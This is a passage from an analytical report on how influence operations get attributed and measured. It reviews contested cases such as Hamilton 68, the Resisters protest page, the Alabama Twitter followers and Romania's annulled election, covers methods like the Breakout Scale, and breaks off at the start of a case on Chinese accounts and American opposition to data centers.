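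The faulty step was to infer who ran the accounts from their opinions and how much they posted. Sixty-five tweets a day is about one every 15 minutes over 16 waking hours, which a person with strong views and plenty of free time can manage. The borrowed photograph was misleading but not evidence of a foreign operator.

The briefing's numbers also deserved more doubt. Ian56 had about 32,000 followers, according to VOA's *The "Troll" That Went Public*. A reach of 23 million is roughly 18,000 per tweet, so the figure probably counted the same followers repeatedly. And if the analysts' 4,000 percent increase included posts by people like Shilling, it partly measured how much real people posted about a poisoning and a chemical attack.

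### Hamilton 68 and its secret list

Hamilton 68, an online dashboard, tracked more than 600 Twitter accounts and showed which hashtags, topics and links they were using most. The Alliance for Securing Democracy, a project of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, hosted it from August 2017 to December 2018. The Alliance never published the list of accounts. When a hashtag rose on the dashboard, news organizations often reported that Russian bots were promoting it. They did this with #ReleaseTheMemo, a Republican campaign to publish a congressional memo, and with hashtags about the school shooting in Parkland, Florida.

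According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Fact Sheet*, the team built the list by looking for networks of accounts that engaged with content from Russian media and known influence operations, then using an algorithm to pick the most influential accounts in those networks. The team did not review every account individually.

Twitter employees used the dashboard's requests for Twitter data to work out which accounts were on the list. They concluded that the accounts were "neither strongly Russian nor strongly bots". In January 2023 the journalist Matt Taibbi published some of their internal emails in the Twitter Files instalment *Move Over, Jayson Blair*. The Daily Dot reported that only 36 of the 644 accounts had been registered in Russia. Taibbi also contacted people on the list, including a Chicago lawyer who had written a book about the American Constitution.

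Yoel Roth, who later led Twitter's trust and safety team, wanted to tell the Alliance that Twitter would publish the list if the Alliance didn't. Roth's colleagues were wary of a public fight, so Twitter never challenged the dashboard openly, though it tried to speak to reporters off the record. Some people on the list learned they were on it only when Taibbi contacted them, more than five years after the dashboard opened.

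The Alliance replied that others had misread its work. It had said publicly during the project that some of the accounts were bots, some were trolls and some were "real users", and that many were not in Russia. It had also disputed news stories that blamed Russia for conservative hashtags. Accounts that Twitter itself later linked to foreign operations had mentioned #ReleaseTheMemo more than 5,000 times, although the Alliance had said at the time that Russian-linked accounts were probably a tiny part of the activity. Taibbi was not persuaded. In Racket News' *Responding to Hamilton 68*, he says he asked the Alliance before publication why hundreds of non-Russians were on the list and received no answer.

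Taibbi's charge of fraud goes further than the evidence, because the published explanations did mention real users. The registration figure is also weaker evidence than it looks, since a careful Russian operator would avoid registering an account in Russia. But the Alliance concedes in its defense that an account could be on the list because its owner often shared Russian state media or moved in the same circles as people who did. It described such accounts as linked to Russian influence activities "wittingly or unwittingly". A reader can't learn what Russia is doing from the hashtags these accounts use.

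Suppose 60 of the accounts belonged to a Russian operation and 580 to sincere Americans. After a school shooting, the Americans would tweet about it, and a hashtag about it would rise on the dashboard even if the Russian accounts did nothing. The dashboard also didn't measure how popular a hashtag was on the rest of Twitter, so a widely used hashtag could look like a Russian project.

Even Clint Watts, one of the dashboard's founders, had doubts about how people were using such claims. In early 2018 he told BuzzFeed that he was not "convinced on this bot thing" and thought the story "overdone", according to an article in The Nation that appears in FPRI's *Fox Fellow Clint Watts Quoted in the Nation* (2018).

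### The Resisters page and a real protest

On July 31, 2018, Facebook (2018) announced that it had removed 32 pages and accounts whose operators were hiding their identities. One of the pages, "Resisters", had created an event page for "No Unite the Right 2 – DC", a protest against a far-right rally in Washington that August.

Facebook had some evidence of a connection to Russia. An account belonging to the Internet Research Agency, the St. Petersburg troll farm, had been an administrator of the Resisters page for only seven minutes, and another of its accounts had shared one of the page's events. Russian trolls had already joined debates about Black Lives Matter, so another attempt to exploit American activism would not have been surprising. But the operators had used VPNs and internet phone services, and Facebook found none of the Russian IP addresses that had sometimes exposed the Internet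 Research Agency before.

Facebook decided not to attribute the activity to any group or country. Alex Stamos, its chief security officer, explained that genuine political groups had also interacted with the troll farm's content, and that anyone could have copied its techniques because Facebook and others had described them publicly. In Facebook's *July 31 Press Call Transcript* (2018), he states this position when a reporter points out that Senator Mark Warner has already blamed the Kremlin.

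This was a careful attribution, and nothing published since the takedown suggests that the Resisters page was what it claimed to be. Facebook's mistake was to then delete the event page as well, although administrators of five legitimate pages were helping to host the event. About 2,600 people had marked themselves as interested, and more than 600 had said they would attend.

The page's removal angered the organizers. The Shut It Down DC coalition conceded that Resisters had created the event page but said that local organizers had supplied its messages, graphics and videos, according to DCist (2018). Manila Bulletin's *Facebook page's removal angers Washington protest organizers* (2018) quotes one of them, Andrew Batcher, as saying, "All the content on the page came from local organizers." Aaron Swartz Day's *Facebook Makes A Huge Mistake* quotes Chelsea Manning, the former Army analyst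 and activist, telling the New York Times that people had been discussing the protest since at least February. Vice reports that a Resisters contact called Mary disappeared after the coalition took over the page.

Facebook said in its announcement that the legitimate pages had "unwittingly" helped build interest in the event. The word makes sense if it means they did not know who ran Resisters, but they did know they were organizing a protest against white nationalists. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab went further in *#TrollTracker*, calling Resisters the "primary organizer" of the march. The lab's examples of awkward English on the page were some evidence that a foreigner had written the posts, but they could not show who had done the organizing work, such as booking buses.

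Nathaniel Gleicher, Facebook's head of cybersecurity policy, said on the press call that the company removed the event instead of leaving it up with a warning because people who had signed up might otherwise attract unwelcome attention. But Facebook could have asked the other hosts first. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, recalls that Facebook found a better solution in 2010 (EFF, 2018). It removed an Egyptian protest page, "We Are All Khaled Said", because the page's administrator was using a false name, then restored it when another administrator stepped in. The page later called for the January 25 protests that began the Egyptian uprising.

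Even EFF, which was defending the protesters, overstated the accusation against the page. It had to correct its article because Facebook had not attributed the Resisters network to anyone.

### Russian-looking followers in Alabama

In October 2017, Roy Moore, the Republican candidate in Alabama's special Senate election, went from about 27,000 Twitter followers on a Friday to 47,000 the following Monday, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roy Moore campaign doesn't know why Russian Twitter bots are following him*. Most of the new followers seemed to be Russian, and many had generic profiles or celebrity photographs. Moore's campaign denied buying them and blamed his Democratic opponent, Doug Jones. *Roy Moore's Twitter account sees a Russian invasion* (Moon, 2017) described Jones's involvement as unlikely.

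The likely explanation emerged a year later. The New York Times obtained an internal report on a secret project by Democratic technology experts, and Jones, by then a senator, attached the newspaper's articles to a request for a federal investigation (Jones, 2019). The report claimed credit for "an elaborate 'false flag' operation" to plant the idea that a Russian botnet was promoting Moore, and for "radicalizing Democrats with a Russian bot scandal." It cited the press coverage as a success.

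The project also ran a Facebook page whose operators posed as conservative Alabamians and encouraged a write-in candidate. The project's $100,000 budget came from Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, who apologized and said he had not known about the project. The Times found no evidence that Jones had known about it. Moore's campaign may therefore have been right that its opponents were behind the followers but wrong to accuse Jones.

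One participant was Jonathon Morgan, chief executive of New Knowledge, a security firm that later wrote a report on Russian disinformation for the Senate Intelligence Committee. Morgan had also worked on Hamilton 68. He told the Times that the botnet scheme "does not ring a bell" and that other people had written the internal report.

It's still not certain who created the followers. The internal report does not say whether the project bought them, and it may claim credit for someone else's work. New Knowledge told the Federal Election Commission (FEC) that it had not used Twitter for its work in Alabama (FEC, *Factual and Legal Analysis*, 2022). The commissioners voted 6 to 0 to dismiss the case, concluding that the alleged conduct, even if it had happened, did not appear to break campaign finance law (FEC, 2022). They therefore did not need to settle who was responsible.

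Whoever was behind the followers, reporters and readers who saw them as Russian support for Moore relied on a clue that was easy to plant. Anyone can follow a candidate on Twitter without the candidate's consent. The followers were evidence that someone wanted to create or exploit an impression of Russian support, but that could have been a Russian operator, a prankster or an opponent.

### Romania's annulled election

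Romania's case is harder because nobody has shown that the accusation is false. On November 24, 2024, Călin Georgescu, a little-known ultranationalist, won the first round of the presidential election. On December 6, two days before the runoff, the Constitutional Court annulled the result. According to the Wilson Center's *In Search of Russia's Digital Trace in Romania's Political Crisis*, the court cited undisclosed use of digital technology and AI in the campaign, as well as violations attributed to "state actors", which other Romanian authorities identified as Russia.

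President Klaus Iohannis had declassified intelligence files on the campaign before the ruling. *Why Romania's election was annulled and what happens next* summarizes their main findings. About 25,000 TikTok accounts that supported Georgescu became very active in the two weeks before the vote. Nearly 800 of them dated from 2016 and had been mostly dormant until the election. Organizers used a Telegram channel to coordinate what the accounts posted, and paid influencers promoted Georgescu, sometimes without naming him.

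This is good evidence of an organized campaign, and the old, dormant accounts suggest that someone acquired or prepared them in advance. But a commercial supplier of fake engagement could also keep a stock of old accounts. The resemblance to Russian methods is weak evidence too, for the reason Stamos gave.

Two weeks after the ruling, the Romanian investigative outlet Snoop.ro reported that part of the TikTok activity had a domestic source. The National Liberal Party, part of the political establishment Georgescu was attacking, had paid for a campaign in which about 130 influencers described the qualities of a good president. Kroet (2024), in *Romanian centre-right party's TikTok campaign used for far-right win*, reports that the agency Kensington Communication picked the influencers and that their videos ended up helping Georgescu, though the payment does not establish that the party wanted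 that result.

Some commentators then made the opposite mistake. bne IntelliNews' *Romanian liberals orchestrated Georgescu campaign funding, investigation reveals* cites the Romanian tax agency's investigation as showing that the Liberals ran Georgescu's TikTok campaign, and argues that a protest vote is a more obvious explanation for the result than Russian interference. But 130 paid influencers do not explain 25,000 accounts. The Liberals could have paid for one part of the activity while someone else ran another, and there could also have been a large protest vote.

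The effect of the campaign is also uncertain. *How TikTok Almost Won the Presidency for Romania's Far-Right Candidate* (Šlerka and Stănoiu, 2024), a journalistic report, concluded that TikTok, other platforms and paid advertisements had helped Georgescu win the first round. Accounts that became active shortly before a sudden rise in support may have caused some of it, but they may also have begun backing a candidate who was already gaining.

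In September 2025 Romanian prosecutors charged Georgescu over an alleged plot against the constitutional order, and the prosecutor general also described a Russian disinformation campaign. The charge is separate from the question of who controlled the TikTok accounts. A year later President Nicușor Dan, who won the new election, was still preparing a report on the annulment and Russian influence, according to Digi24's *Nicușor Dan a explicat „miza" raportului despre anularea alegerilor din 2024* (2026).

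In November 2026 AUR, a nationalist opposition party, published a report of more than 400 pages on the annulment of the 2024 presidential election, accusing the Constitutional Court, the intelligence services and the European Commission (Rachieru, 2026, *Ce cuprinde raportul AUR despre anularea alegerilor prezidențiale din 2024*). AUR has an obvious interest in blaming them. The court's president, Simina Tănăsescu, has defended the annulment as a decision that drew the world's attention to the risks of digital technology and AI (Ilie, 2026, *Președinta CCR vorbește despre anularea alegerilor din 2024*).

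In response to AUR, Dan said that Russian influence was not the legal ground for the annulment (Nitu, *Nicușor Dan, despre anularea alegerilor prezidențiale*, 2026). The distinction is reasonable, because a court can find that hidden payments made an election unfair without knowing who paid. But for two years many people had understood the annulment as a response to Russian interference. On December 6, 2026, its second anniversary, there was still no official report (Digi24, *Doi ani de la anularea alegerilor prezidențiale din 2024 și niciun raport*, 2026).

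The court had little time, and waiting for complete proof would have meant holding the runoff. But the authorities who named Russia could still have separated what they knew from what they suspected. They had evidence of common direction and hidden payments, but had published none connecting the 25,000 accounts to the Russian state. Romanians are therefore still arguing about the attribution that accompanied the court's decision to annul the election.

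### Serbia's "color revolution"

Serbian President Aleksandar Vučić and other officials repeatedly called a protest movement that thousands of people could see in the streets an attempted "color revolution" with foreign backing. The term originally referred to uprisings such as those in Georgia in 2003 and Ukraine in 2004, and many governments now use it to mean a foreign-organized overthrow. The Serbian protests followed the collapse of a concrete canopy at the Novi Sad railway station on November 1, 2024, which killed 16 people. Students began occupying university buildings and demanded that the government publish the documents on the station's renovation and prosecute those responsible.

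The accusation combines foreign location, state direction and dependence (claims 3, 4 and 7). To support it, officials would need evidence that someone abroad had instructed the students, and that the protests would have been much smaller without foreign help. They pointed instead to foreign money for Serbian civic organizations. In February 2025 police searched the offices of several such groups in an investigation of American aid.

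Officials applied evidence about foreign-funded organizations to a different group of people, the student protesters. A grant to an election-monitoring group does not show that anyone instructed students at another institution. The students made their decisions in open assemblies, and a fatal accident at a newly renovated station gave them an obvious reason to protest. A government may still have good reasons to check how organizations spend foreign grants, which are real and often public.

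The protests targeted Vučić's government, which gave officials a strong reason to prefer a foreign explanation to one about corruption and building safety, though that doesn't make their accusation false. A foreign government could well have tried to exploit the protests, but evidence of such an attempt would not show that it had started them.

### Foreign accounts and the MAGA movement

A more recent claim is still unresolved. In reports published in 2025, the Network Contagion Research Institute (NCRI), an American research group, argued that foreign and inauthentic accounts were distorting debate inside Donald Trump's MAGA movement. One report was about Nick Fuentes, a white nationalist streamer with a following among young people on the right. NCRI argued that coordinated accounts, many anonymous and some apparently foreign, had inflated his influence by retweeting him repeatedly within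 minutes.

Enthusiastic fans who have turned on notifications also retweet quickly, and a streamer can ask viewers to retweet posts quickly during a broadcast. People who hold extreme views have good reason to stay anonymous. A fair control group would be the most devoted followers of other streamers who make similar requests.

In this case too, an account's foreign location doesn't show that a state directs it. An account in South Asia or Africa that promotes an American streamer may belong to a sincere fan, a business selling engagement, or someone hoping to earn X's payments to popular accounts. Even if NCRI is right that foreign accounts made Fuentes look more popular than he was, a headline about a foreign operation inside MAGA could still be wrong.

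### How often attributions are wrong

Nobody has measured the error rate of published attributions. The known mistakes can't be used to estimate it, because they came to light in unusual ways. Shilling was willing to appear on television. The public learned who was on the Hamilton 68 list, and where the Alabama followers had probably come from, only after journalists obtained internal documents. An anonymous activist who loses an account may complain to a few friends and give up, so the absence of a scandal is not evidence that an attribution was right.

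To calculate how often attributions are wrong, researchers would need a complete list of attributions and a reliable way to check each one. No complete list exists because governments keep some findings secret, and attributions inherited from earlier reports would inflate the count. Checking is even harder, because the decisive evidence is usually in private login records or intelligence files, and operators seldom confess. Criminal cases confirm some attributions, but they are not a representative sample because prosecutors choose the cases they expect to win.

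Researchers would also have to decide what counts as an error. Facebook correctly said that the people behind Resisters were hiding their identities, but it treated the protest as if it belonged to them. Counting the whole case as correct or incorrect would hide the part that mattered most to the organizers. False-positive rates for bot detectors don't solve this problem, because they measure mistakes about single accounts, not about who directed a network or whether a movement depended on it.

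Pamment and Smith found 19 original attributions among the 59 reports they reviewed. Even if someone could check all 19 and found no mistakes, the sample is so small that the true error rate could still be as high as about 15 percent, at 95 percent confidence. An accuser's reputation is therefore a poor substitute for evidence in a new dispute, such as the one over Chinese accounts and American data centers.

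The known cases are useful mainly for deciding which inferences to check before publication. The table includes the Romania and NCRI cases because their conclusions are disputed, though no one has proved them wrong.

| Case | What the evidence supported | Faulty or disputed step | A check that would have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| British "bots" | Two prolific accounts shared Kremlin positions | Inferring who ran the accounts from their opinions and activity | Contact the owners and look for a connection to Russia |
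| Hamilton 68 | The listed accounts belonged to networks that engaged with Russian content | Treating the list's hashtags as Russian activity | Review a random sample of the accounts and compare their hashtags with the rest of Twitter |
| Resisters | People with hidden identities created the event page | Treating a real protest as part of the fake network | Ask the other hosts and replace the administrator |
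| Alabama followers | Someone had sent Moore Russian-looking followers | Trusting a clue that anyone could plant | Ask who else could have produced it, and at what cost |
| Romania | Organizers coordinated accounts and paid influencers | Naming a state without public evidence of its control | Trace the money and control behind each part of the campaign |
| Serbia | Some civic groups received foreign money | Applying evidence about those groups to the students | Look for instructions or payments to the student assemblies |
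| NCRI and Fuentes | Some accounts retweeted quickly and repeatedly | Inferring fake support from behavior that fans can share | Compare the accounts with other streamers' most active fans |

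## Measuring how much of a movement an operation accounts for

Officials who blame a protest on foreigners usually mean that the foreigners changed events, not just that they were active online. That is an accusation about effect and dependence (claims 6 and 7), and evidence about who runs the accounts can't establish either.

Dependence is a comparison with something nobody can observe, which is how large the movement would be without the operation:

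dependence = 1 − (size without the operation / actual size)

In the river town, the residents' association had 4,000 members before the first fake account appeared. Suppose a post by the fake accounts brings in 300 more, none of whom would have joined otherwise. Dependence is then 1 − 4,000 / 4,300, or about 7 percent. If 200 of the 300 would have joined anyway, it is about 2 percent. Investigators have to estimate how many would have joined anyway from indirect evidence, and each kind of evidence has its own limitations.

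### Engagement from outside the network

The simplest measure is how many likes, shares and replies an operation gets from accounts it doesn't control. Investigators have to exclude reactions from the network's own accounts, because operators often have them boost each other's posts. *The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020) describes a pro-Chinese network with hundreds of accounts on YouTube, Facebook and Twitter whose posts got reactions only from the network itself.

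In October 2022 Twitter gave researchers data on six networks with technical links to China or Iran, all of which had posted about that year's American midterm elections. In *Assessing Inauthentic Networks Commenting on the US Midterms*, DiResta, Cryst and colleagues (2022) counted 705,864 tweets, of which 592,333 (84 percent) had no likes. They concluded that real Americans still dominated the conversations these networks had tried to join.

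The total includes two exceptions. One network of 16 accounts joined a left-leaning community whose members follow each other back, and the network's 24,579 tweets received about 1.36 million likes. Its most popular tweet, which said that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had turned down asylum, received 29,120. Real people probably supplied many of those likes, but most of those people would already have admired Zelenskyy.

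The other exception had only five accounts. The main one, 10Votes81, posed as a progressive advocacy group. It had 2,244 followers, and its most popular tweet drew 612 engagements. Yet John Fetterman, then running for the Senate, thanked it for its support, a candidate for county commissioner in Texas shared its endorsement, and a Washington television station quoted one of its tweets. A Reddit account that seems to have belonged to the same group had earned more than 150,000 points from other users and appeared to moderate a political forum. 10Votes81 drew far fewer likes than the network of 16, but it got closer to people who run campaigns.

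Engagement counts also miss the help an operation gives to other people's posts. *Understanding the Communist Party of China's Information Operations* (2021) examined a network in which 52 percent of the tweets were retweets. Only three of the 25 accounts the network mentioned most belonged to it. Counting likes on the network's own tweets would leave out most of its activity.

Operations seem to depend on outsiders for their biggest successes. *Five Myths About Influence Operations*, posted in June 2026, covers 25,076,853 tweets from 9,071 accounts in seven state campaigns. Amplification by the campaigns' own accounts supplied only 0.10 to 5.31 percent of the reach of their most successful posts (the top percentile). The rest came from accounts outside the known networks.

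That result suggests that the campaigns had a considerable effect through their top posts, which could not have spread so far if only the operators had shared them. It doesn't prove that the campaigns had little effect, or that the outside audience was sincere. Some of the outside accounts may have belonged to undetected operations, and the paper leaves that question open.

The seven campaigns appear to have followed scripts instead of adjusting to what got attention. An operation that used a language model to learn from each day's results might do better, so the performance of old campaigns may not predict that of new ones.

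### Share of the conversation

An operation that reaches a large audience may still account for only a small part of a debate. News reports said that up to 126 million Facebook users could have seen posts by the Internet Research Agency, the Russian troll farm, between 2015 and 2017. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how much else those people saw.

*Did State-sponsored Trolls Shape the 2016 US Presidential Election Discourse?* (Salamanos, 2020) ranked 9.9 million Twitter users by their influence on how posts spread, and looked for 822 accounts that Twitter had identified as state-sponsored trolls. One was in the top 100 and four were in the top 1,000. If influence were random, fewer than 0.1 trolls would be expected in the top 1,000, so the trolls were unusually successful for individual accounts, but they made up only 0.4 percent of that group. Twitter has since suspended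 22 percent of the ordinary accounts in the top 1,000, and if some of those were also fake, the count of four is too low.

The share also depends on which conversation the investigator measures. In the river town, fake accounts might write 300 of the 400 posts under a hashtag about the smelter while the residents organize by telephone and in a church hall. The operation would then account for 75 percent of the posts under the hashtag but almost none of the movement.

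### Russian tweets and American voters

Few researchers have been able to connect what people saw with what they later thought. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) did so for the 2016 US presidential election. The polling firm YouGov questioned 1,496 American Twitter users in April 2016 and again just before the vote, then asked afterward how they had voted. The researchers collected 1.2 billion posts from the accounts these people followed and searched them for posts by the Russian accounts that Twitter had identified.

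In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's feed contained about four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 posts from national news media and 35 from politicians. Most people's feeds contained no Russian posts on a typical day, because 1 percent of respondents accounted for 70 percent of the exposure. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents did.

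Eady and colleagues then compared each person's answers over time. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in people's positions on eight issues, their view of how far apart the candidates were, or their voting. The estimated effect on support for Donald Trump was a fall of 0.18 percentage points, with a 90 percent interval from a fall of 1.15 points to a rise of 0.78 points.

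This is the best evidence available on the Russian tweets, but it has limits. The study didn't assign exposure at random, and people don't necessarily read every post in their feeds. One percent of the sample is about 15 people, so the study provides little evidence about how heavy exposure would affect anyone who wasn't already a committed Republican. The interval also doesn't rule out a very small effect, which can matter in a close election. Trump won Michigan by about 0.2 points. The study doesn't cover Facebook or the emails that Russian hackers stole from Democrats.

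An earlier study, quoted in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023), also found no substantial effects on the attitudes of frequent Twitter users who interacted with Russian accounts. The study covered one month in late 2017, after Twitter had removed many of those accounts.

Both studies measured attitudes, and Eady and colleagues also measured votes. Neither measured whether people joined a protest. They are only indirect evidence of how much a movement depends on an operation, because an operation could bring people who already agree with a cause to a protest without changing their opinions.

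### The Breakout Scale

Nimmo proposed the Breakout Scale for investigators who need a quick estimate while an operation is still running. They find where the operation first placed its material, then track whether the material spreads to new audiences.

| Category | How far the material gets | Nimmo's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | A 2017 campaign accusing Polish protesters of astroturfing, which produced 15,000 tweets in minutes and died within hours |
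| 2 | Several communities on one platform, or one community on several platforms | The pro-Chinese network that reacted only to itself |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | The QAnon conspiracy theory before the press noticed it |
| 4 | Mainstream news | An Iranian operation's false story about Qatar's World Cup, which Reuters briefly reported |
| 5 | Celebrities or politicians | Trump's claim that Google was hiding bad news about Hillary Clinton |
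| 6 | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | The theft and release of Democratic Party emails, which led senior officials to resign |

The scale is useful because it relies on events that others can check. But Nimmo is clear that it measures potential impact, and a high category can describe a very small event. In May 2016 the Internet Research Agency organized two opposing rallies in Houston and invited people to bring guns to one of them. That put the operation in Category Six. Fewer than a dozen people came to the anti-Muslim rally and about 60 to the counter-protest, and nobody was hurt.

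An investigator who applies the scale to a real movement has to track the operation's own material, such as a particular video or an unusual misspelling. Otherwise the investigator will credit the operation with the movement's successes. If the river town's residents persuade the council to reject the smelter, the thirty fake accounts that also opposed it have not reached Category Six.

The scale suits operations that aim to go viral. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that it works poorly for those that build relationships, settle into communities or try to affect AI models' answers. It cites a service that Anthropic exposed in 2025, which used the company's Claude model to run political personas for paying clients. 10Votes81 took a similar approach and was not especially viral. EU DisinfoLab, a research organization, compared other scales and found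 that they use different terms for impact, so a "high" rating on one may not match a "high" rating on another.

### Who raised an argument first

If a movement was making an argument before the operation started, the operation did not invent that argument. Investigators can establish this with little effort from dated posts, leaflets and court filings. This check cannot show that the operation had no effect, because an operation that started later may still have mattered.

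Fact-checkers had debunked the story about Google and Clinton, for example, by June 2016. The Russian state outlet Sputnik revived it at length on September 12, and the conservative site Breitbart repeated it the next day, naming Sputnik as its source. Trump used it in a speech on September 28. Nimmo concludes that Russia didn't create the story but that Sputnik played the pivotal part in getting it to American conservatives.

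The earliest surviving post is also weaker evidence of where an idea began than it seems. It may be a copy of a deleted post or of a message in a private group. Two people can have the same idea independently, particularly when it is an obvious reaction to the news.

### Russian accounts on both sides of Black Lives Matter

Black Lives Matter began with a Facebook post in 2013, after a jury acquitted the man who shot Trayvon Martin, a Black teenager. The Internet Research Agency, a Russian organization, was targeting the movement by 2015. The order of events rules out a Russian origin, so the open questions are how much attention the agency got and what effect that attention had.

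Arif, Stewart and Starbird (2018), in *Acting the Part*, collected tweets from 2016 that mentioned both shootings and either Black Lives Matter or one of the slogans its critics used. When Twitter later published a list of troll accounts, they recognized some of them from their own data. They mapped who retweeted whom among 22,020 accounts, nearly all of which fell into two clusters, one supporting the movement and one opposing it. The map included 29 troll accounts, 22 on the supporting side and seven on the opposing side. The troll accounts' posts circulated within each side but rarely crossed to the other.

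The trolls made up 0.13 percent of the accounts but received 1,960 of the 58,698 retweets, or 3.3 percent. Two of them, @BleepThePolice and @Crystal1Johnson, were among the ten most-retweeted accounts on the supporting side. The disguises were convincing enough that Twitter's chief executive and one of the researchers had retweeted troll accounts.

Arif and colleagues decline to estimate impact from these figures. Their collection covered only tweets about shootings and was incomplete, and Twitter's list missed some trolls and wrongly included at least one account. They think most of the nearly 22,000 other accounts belonged to sincere believers. An official who called this debate Russian would have mischaracterized almost all of its participants.

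The operation may also have hurt the movement it joined. The trolls posing as supporters made harsh attacks on the police, while those posing as opponents called the movement hateful. One supposed supporter circulated images that falsely claimed to show a New York police officer sexually assaulting a Black girl. Arif and colleagues point out that the images could stir up anger at the police at first, and then at the movement once people had debunked them. If the trolls drove away more people than they attracted, dependence was negative, and the movement would have been larger without them.

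### Polls, meetings and votes

Offline evidence is usually the strongest evidence against dependence. A poll, a membership list or a crowded public meeting from before the operation shows that the support already existed, but not how much the movement would have grown afterward without the operation. A poll also measures how many people agree, not how many take part. Some movements begin within days of a death or an accident, so they have no earlier history to check.

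Deception and real support were both easy to find in the case of Poland's border patrols. In the summer of 2025, the activist Robert Bąkiewicz's Border Defense Movement organized citizens to look for migrants along the German border. *Inauthentic networks fuel Poland’s border vigilante movement* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), draws on more than 370,000 posts, comments and video transcripts.

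DFRLab found 15 Facebook pages, with names like "I Love Poland", that posted the same article about a citizen's arrest within four minutes. It also examined a 17,800-member group where Bąkiewicz often posted. Of the 30 accounts that ran the group, 22 presented themselves as news outlets, but their websites were inactive or for sale. Real politicians used AI as well. Three members of parliament shared an AI-generated picture of migrants crossing a border, and the right-wing Confederation party advertised protests with AI-made images of threatening dark-skinned men.

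The word "fuel" in DFRLab's title overstates this evidence. The 15 pages got almost no engagement, although the largest had more than 150,000 followers. Online activity rose around real events, including the killing of a woman in Toruń, a day of protest and an injury to a soldier. On July 19, Confederation held 110 events in more than 70 cities. EU DisinfoLab (2025) dates very negative Polish attitudes toward migration to at least the 2021 crisis on the Belarusian border, though false stories may have shaped those attitudes too.

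The coordinated accounts may still have done harm. Bąkiewicz posted a photograph of a female border guard and asked people to identify her, and users shared it 256 times from the group. Most of his other posts there got fewer than ten shares. This is some evidence that the group helped direct attention at her, but not that Poles would have stayed home without the group. DFRLab could not determine who managed the network, so the case doesn't establish foreign or state direction either.

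A campaign about the Polish-Czech border comes much closer to satisfying claim 7. Polskie Radio's *Fake accounts, AI images fueled campaign to invent Poland-Czech border dispute* (2026) reports that the operators used AI images, paid Facebook advertisements and an invented local resident named "Adam Sikora". They also promoted a fabricated demonstration in the Czech town of Třinec. Investigators could have quickly told this campaign from the Polish patrols by looking for people who had attended the demonstration.

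### Fake accounts around Iran's protests

Kermani and colleagues studied popular tweets about Iran's protests over the death of Mahsa Amini in September 2022. Their coders judged most of the popular pro-regime accounts to be uncoordinated. They also looked for accounts that seemed to be infiltrating the opposition, and classed 18.3 percent of 1,388 accounts, or about 254, as suspicious. The suspicious accounts wrote 9.8 percent of the 6,170 popular tweets from those 1,388 accounts. This is roughly 600 tweets, or 0.8 percent of the 78,088 popular tweets in the whole collection. A study of popular tweets can't count infiltrators who worked in small groups or private messages.

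Another operation took the protesters' side. *We Say You Want a Revolution* (Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Canadian research group Citizen Lab, describes a network of more than 50 fake X profiles that used AI and urged Iranians to overthrow their government. Citizen Lab judged that an Israeli government body, or a contractor working closely with one, most likely ran the network. The network timed at least some of its posts to match Israel's military campaign against Iran in June 2025. Dawn (2025) reports that it also used real protest hashtags such as "Death to Khamenei".

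An Iranian official who cited this network as proof that the opposition is an Israeli invention would be wrong about the 2022 Amini protests, because Citizen Lab found that the operators created the network in 2023 and hardly used it until January 2025. For later protests, the official would need evidence that the profiles had led people to take part. The hashtag isn't such evidence, because the operators took it from the protesters.

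Some movements attract operations with opposing aims. In June 2026 DFRLab reported that two networks had been active on the Facebook pages of Filipino activists. A domestic network attacked the activists to discredit them, while a Chinese network exploited the same pages to attack the government. Anyone measuring the activists' support by activity on their pages would have to exclude what both networks posted.

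### Effects that engagement counts miss

An operation with low engagement may still have had an effect, because it can reach people through someone else's post, which then gets the likes and shares. In January 2017 the Los Angeles Times included tweets from two Russian troll accounts in an article about Starbucks and refugees. The article's readers saw the tweets without adding to the accounts' engagement counts. A fake think tank's website might also have no followers but appear near the top of the search results for an obscure subject.

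An operation may also reach people through AI chatbots, if the chatbots repeat material from its websites or were trained on it. There is little evidence yet on how often this happens or whether it persuades anyone. An investigator can ask several chatbots the same neutral questions many times and check whether the answers cite the operation's pages. A citation would be evidence that the material reaches chatbot users, but not that it changes their minds.

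The possibility that an operation had influence through these routes is a good reason to keep looking, but it isn't evidence that it did. Someone who says an operation worked through the press or a politician should be able to name the article or the speech. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, DiResta warns that evidence of effort is not evidence of impact, and notes that the Chinese accounts posting about American data centers had essentially no audience. AI makes effort an even poorer guide to impact because it makes posts easier to produce. Graphika's *Cheap Tricks* found that AI had made campaigns faster and larger, but their content remained poor.

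News coverage of the operation may be the most important indirect route, since a network that almost nobody followed can reach millions of people on the day it is announced. Eady and colleagues suggest that Russia's social media campaign may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had succeeded, which led some to doubt the election. Nimmo's scale also allows for this, since hostile coverage can introduce an operation to a new audience.

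## A worked case: Chinese accounts and American opposition to data centers, 2026

AI companies run their models in data centers, buildings full of computers that can use as much electricity as a city. In 2026, opposition to new data centers became a major issue in American politics. Investors, members of Congress and technology companies blamed China for some or all of the opposition, and investigators did find Chinese accounts posting about data centers.

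### The opposition before the accusations

In August 2025, a poll by Heatmap, an energy news site, found registered voters evenly split over having a data center near them. By May 2026, 71 percent were opposed and 21 percent in favor (Masley 2026, *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*). A Gallup poll in March also put opposition at 71 percent, with 75 percent of Democrats and 63 percent of Republicans opposed. Only 53 percent would oppose a nuclear plant nearby (Roth 2026, *Will reports of foreign influence campaigns be used to discredit valid criticisms*).

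Masley traces the public's worries to American newspapers and to the social media videos that repeated the newspapers' claims, though such a fast change can look suspicious. Masley reaches this view despite generally favoring building and thinking many of the worries are exaggerated.

### Kevin O'Leary and the Utah "cells"

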